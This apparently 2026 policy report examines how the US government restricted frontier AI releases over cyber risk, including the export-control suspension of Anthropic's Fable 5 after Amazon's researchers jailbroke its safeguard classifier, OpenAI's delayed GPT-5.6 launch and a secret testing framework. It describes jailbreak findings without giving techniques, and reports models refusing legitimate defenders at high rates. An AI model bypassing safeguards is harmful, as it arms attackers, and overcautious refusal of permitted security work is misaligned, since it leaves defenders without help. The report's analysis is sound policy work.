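Safeguards also block people trying to protect software. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

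The companies have responded with tiered access, which seems to help those who are admitted. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an early customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that comment for its own announcement, so it is weak evidence about the average customer. Daybreak Blue, the level OpenAI recommends to most defenders, is less help to those who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable, because it raised the completion rate for advanced requests only to 2.0%. Those defenders have to apply for Red, and even there the newest model went first to a small, selected group.

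A large security company can wait for approval and assign someone to the paperwork, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings may not bother. Defenders lose the most when attackers can already find the same flaws with an open-weight model, because the safeguards then delay the maintainer but not the attacker.

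## How the US government has used test results to restrict and permit access

In June 2026 Anthropic judged Fable 5 safe enough to release. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department overruled that judgement with an export-control order, and eighteen days later it withdrew the order. Officials have since influenced other releases. They have published almost none of the evidence behind these decisions, so outsiders have to infer it from leaked letters, company statements and a lawsuit.

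### From the order to its withdrawal

The department may have reversed its own position. People close to the matter said that agencies within the department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story published in the Irish Times. The Miami Herald has a similar claim from a person close to Anthropic. The government does not appear to have confirmed it.

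At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed an "individually-validated license" before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched the models off for everyone.

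Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides talked every day. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

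| Decision | Evidence known to the public | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic's system card | What the government's own testers found before the launch |
| June 12: Commerce restricts both models | Descriptions of Amazon's report, and claims by unnamed officials | The report, the NSA's check of it, and the grounds for fearing foreign military use |
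| June 26: Commerce allows Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Lutnick's statement that "appropriate safeguards are in place" | Which safeguards he meant, who was on the list and how officials chose them |
| June 30: Commerce lifts the controls | Anthropic's account of its retrained classifier and of CAISI's tests | CAISI's results, and the standard that Fable 5 had to meet |

The jailbreak does little to explain the treatment of Mythos 5. It lacks most of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers bypassed, so the technique gave its users nothing they didn't already have. Officials presumably let Mythos 5 return first because they knew who would be using it, but on June 12, too, only vetted organisations had access. Officials may also have worried about those organisations, for example because of the suspected Chinese access that Semafor had reported. Lutnick's second letter fits this reading,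 because he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods ending up with someone other than the approved buyer.

The June 30 decision has the best public evidence behind it, though nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Lutnick posted on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #76* describes a letter in which he reportedly listed what Anthropic had agreed to do: find and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these terms specifies how hard the model has to be to jailbreak.

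### How using a chatbot became an export

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something it could previously export freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, administers the export rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreigner in the world.

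Export law also applies inside the United States, through "deemed exports". If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. Lutnick treated access to Fable 5 as such a release, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff.

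The main legal doubt is whether somebody who types a prompt and reads the answer has received the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or code, and that BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three BIS opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 put remote use of software outside export law. All three were still on the BIS website. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

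Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities this way through almost 29 million exchanges. But this shows only that access on an industrial scale can transfer technology, and most users ask a few questions a day. The export rules also weaken Commerce's argument, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it.

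The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead treating some of the model's answers as controlled technology. This fits the government's worry better, since a working exploit is useful to whoever receives it. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers.

One of the two legal grounds he cited is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power. In a letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice as the same provision requires (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

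The other ground allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gives this fear some factual basis, but it found no precedent for applying the provision to foreigners of every country. A risk from Chinese military intelligence does not seem to justify cutting off a bank in Toronto.

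Harvard Law Review also raises an exception for software that is already widely available. Anthropic might have struggled to use this defence together with its better one, that users never received the model, because that would mean the company had not distributed it to them.

No court had settled these questions when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little to decide. Officials could therefore use the same power again without knowing whether a court would uphold it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish a control specifying the technical features it considers dangerous, so that every developer could tell whether its models were covered.

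### The case for acting at once

On June 12 officials had good reason to worry, because they knew of a working bypass and could not tell from one test how much of the model's capability it unlocked. Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had argued that Fable 5 was safe for general use only because of its safeguards. If the bypass had unlocked everything the model could do, criminals could have collected working exploits within days and would still have had them after a fix to the classifier. The government could reverse a suspension, and it later did. A short pause was therefore defensible even if officials thought a serious breach was unlikely.

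They also had few other tools. The president's executive order of June 2 gave them no way to stop a release, and a new law would have taken months. An is-informed letter needs no hearing and takes effect immediately.

Officials say they tried persuasion first. A senior official, speaking to Fox Business, accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and an official familiar with the calls said the company had claimed its chief executive was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. If so, Anthropic should have treated even a finding it thought trivial as urgent.

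These reasons justify only part of what the government did. The uncertainty about the bypass should have shrunk quickly once the NSA or CAISI tried the technique on hard tasks, while the harm to defenders grew every day. The suspension lasted well over two weeks, and no official has explained what the government still didn't know after the first few days. Annoyance at Anthropic's attitude is a different kind of reason, because a company's attitude doesn't show how dangerous a bug is.

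A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. If so, the government could have told Anthropic exactly what to block and set a deadline. Anthropic's side says officials instead gave the company 90 minutes and no details.

Another problem with export control was that it restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for Americans and foreigners. Lutnick's letter barred only foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in London lost access. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to its purpose, because allies needed the models for their own defence.

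### Whether the same standard would stop every release

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This argument assumes that every frontier model can be jailbroken, which is well supported. UK AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, and Toner said it is widely agreed that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. The security professionals who signed the open letter to the government added that other models already gave the same help, and the government had not acted against those models.

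Anthropic's conclusion was too broad in June, because officials were worried about a bypass of a Mythos-class model and considered rival models to be below that level. A rule limited to models at that level or above would have stopped Fable 5 and very little else. Rivals soon caught up, so the conclusion did not stay too broad for long. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a general release in September, although jailbreak prompts had sometimes got past the model's own training in OpenAI's tests. A rule requiring a recall after any successful jailbreak would probably have blocked Astra's release or taken the model offline within days.

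The four members of Congress asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, what would get the order rescinded, and who would decide. A developer that knew the answers could have judged whether its next model was at risk.

According to some reports of the talks, officials went further and demanded a model that was impossible to jailbreak. No developer could have met that demand. No one could have confirmed that a model met it either, because a run of failed attacks only puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. A government that insisted on it would in effect be banning the model, even though it would appear to be asking for a repair.

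The known terms of Fable 5's return were much weaker than the perfection officials may have asked for in June. Anthropic retrained the classifier to block Amazon's technique and made promises about how it would handle the next bypass. By the company's own figures, the new version still lets a small fraction of attempts through.

### GPT-5.6 and the promise of earlier testing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, it released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and said the government had asked for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad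 launch.

No jailbreak report is known to have prompted this request. OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter attributes the delay to cybersecurity concerns like those about Fable 5. The government therefore apparently restricted GPT-5.6 because of its abilities alone, whereas it restricted Fable 5 after a safeguard failed. Nobody has published what officials learned in the twelve days before they changed their minds. They may have found that the safeguards held, or the trusted partners may have needed the time to patch their software. OpenAI complied but wrote that it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default".

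Four days after OpenAI's limited release, Anthropic made its own commitments to the government. It promised to give chosen agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers. It would also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share each new safeguard for independent testing, provide computing power for government research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

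The most useful of these promises is to let the government test safeguards as well as abilities, since the dispute in June was about a safeguard. But early testing alone would not have prevented that dispute. Anthropic says the US government had already helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The two sides had not agreed in advance which failures would matter.

### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

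President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

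Secrecy keeps the test tasks out of models' training data and away from attackers, who could use any tasks built on unpatched flaws. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests for the mistakes that have distorted public benchmarks, such as stopping a run too early or counting a model's refusal as inability to do the task. Developers see the results only when the agencies consider it appropriate, so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

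The reason for keeping the framework itself secret is less clear. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They then decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that, as a result, companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

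Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials sensibly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release.

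The framework excludes open models. This is a serious gap, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to join an American review anyway. But an American company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, has tried to get the framework published. In August, it used the Freedom of Information Act to request the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that the president had ordered agencies to classify only the testing process, and that officials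 had already shown the framework to private companies.

The government still refused to release the records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and asserted that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which lists the framework as seven pages long and dated July 31. The only document the government cited for the legal authority was a draft of an executive order from May.

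The other 28 records are messages to AI companies about which partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had settled the rules for doing so. There is a fair case for hiding the partners' names, since attackers would like to know which banks and utilities have the best tools and which don't, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing them.

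### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". He made the argument for the center and again on the legal site Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which lists what the public still does not know about the framework. Critics on the right agree. In June, *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) described the executive order as involuntary preapproval labeled as voluntary.

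The description can be checked against what licensing systems normally have.

| Usual feature of licensing | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company needs permission before it sells the product | No law requires it, but OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials agreed |
| The government can stop a company that goes ahead without permission | Commerce showed with Fable 5 that it could, at least for a few weeks |
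| The rules cover everyone who makes the product | Only leading closed models |
| The criteria are public | No |
| A company can appeal | No known procedure, apart from going to court |

For eighteen days in June, Anthropic formally needed a licence to serve foreign users. Whether developers needed de facto permission after that depends on what would have happened to a company that refused the government's requests, and none of the leading developers is known to have done so. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. It may have wanted to cooperate anyway, but it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business.

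The administration can point to the order's express disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer applies to only one section of the order. Lutnick suspended Fable 5 under a different law, so he did not break the president's promise. According to another article in Just Security, courts would quickly block mandatory licensing that had no basis in statute, but that protects companies only if someone sues. Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding and complied, while a small customer went to court.

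Conner's phrase fits how the largest developers had to behave in the summer of 2026, but whether it fits the autumn is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September despite giving it the highest cyber risk rating, and there is no public sign that officials delayed it. They may have approved it privately, or they may have had no objection. "System" also suggests more order than there was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", which is closer to what happened to Anthropic, and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

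Most of the critics think the government should have some power. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The critics all object to secrecy, because a company that can't see the criteria can't tell a security judgement from favouritism. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but there might be no way to find out under the current arrangement.

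### Britain tests but does not license

The British government's testing body, UK AISI, examines leading models, often before release, and publishes many of its results, but it cannot order a company to delay or withdraw a model.

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 found a universal jailbreak, a far broader failure than the one Amazon reported in its test of Fable 5. OpenAI updated its safeguards and released the model. UK AISI could not confirm the fix because the test version was faulty, and this was disclosed publicly. Amazon's finding led to two models being taken offline worldwide, but the public has still not seen it.

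A weakness of the British approach is that OpenAI could go ahead with the release before anyone outside the company had verified its repair. An agency with the power to delay it could have insisted on a working copy first. But publication lets other people judge the evidence, including the mistakes. UK AISI disclosed the router error that made its hardest simulated network easier to attack, so readers could adjust their conclusions.

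The US agency CAISI could do the same. It has published detailed assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with scores and descriptions of how their safeguards performed, but its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is public only as one sentence in an Anthropic announcement. The June order also presumably shut out UK AISI, because most of its staff are foreign nationals under American law. While the order applied, one of the few teams that had made real progress against Fable 5's safeguards could not help determine how serious the new bypass was.
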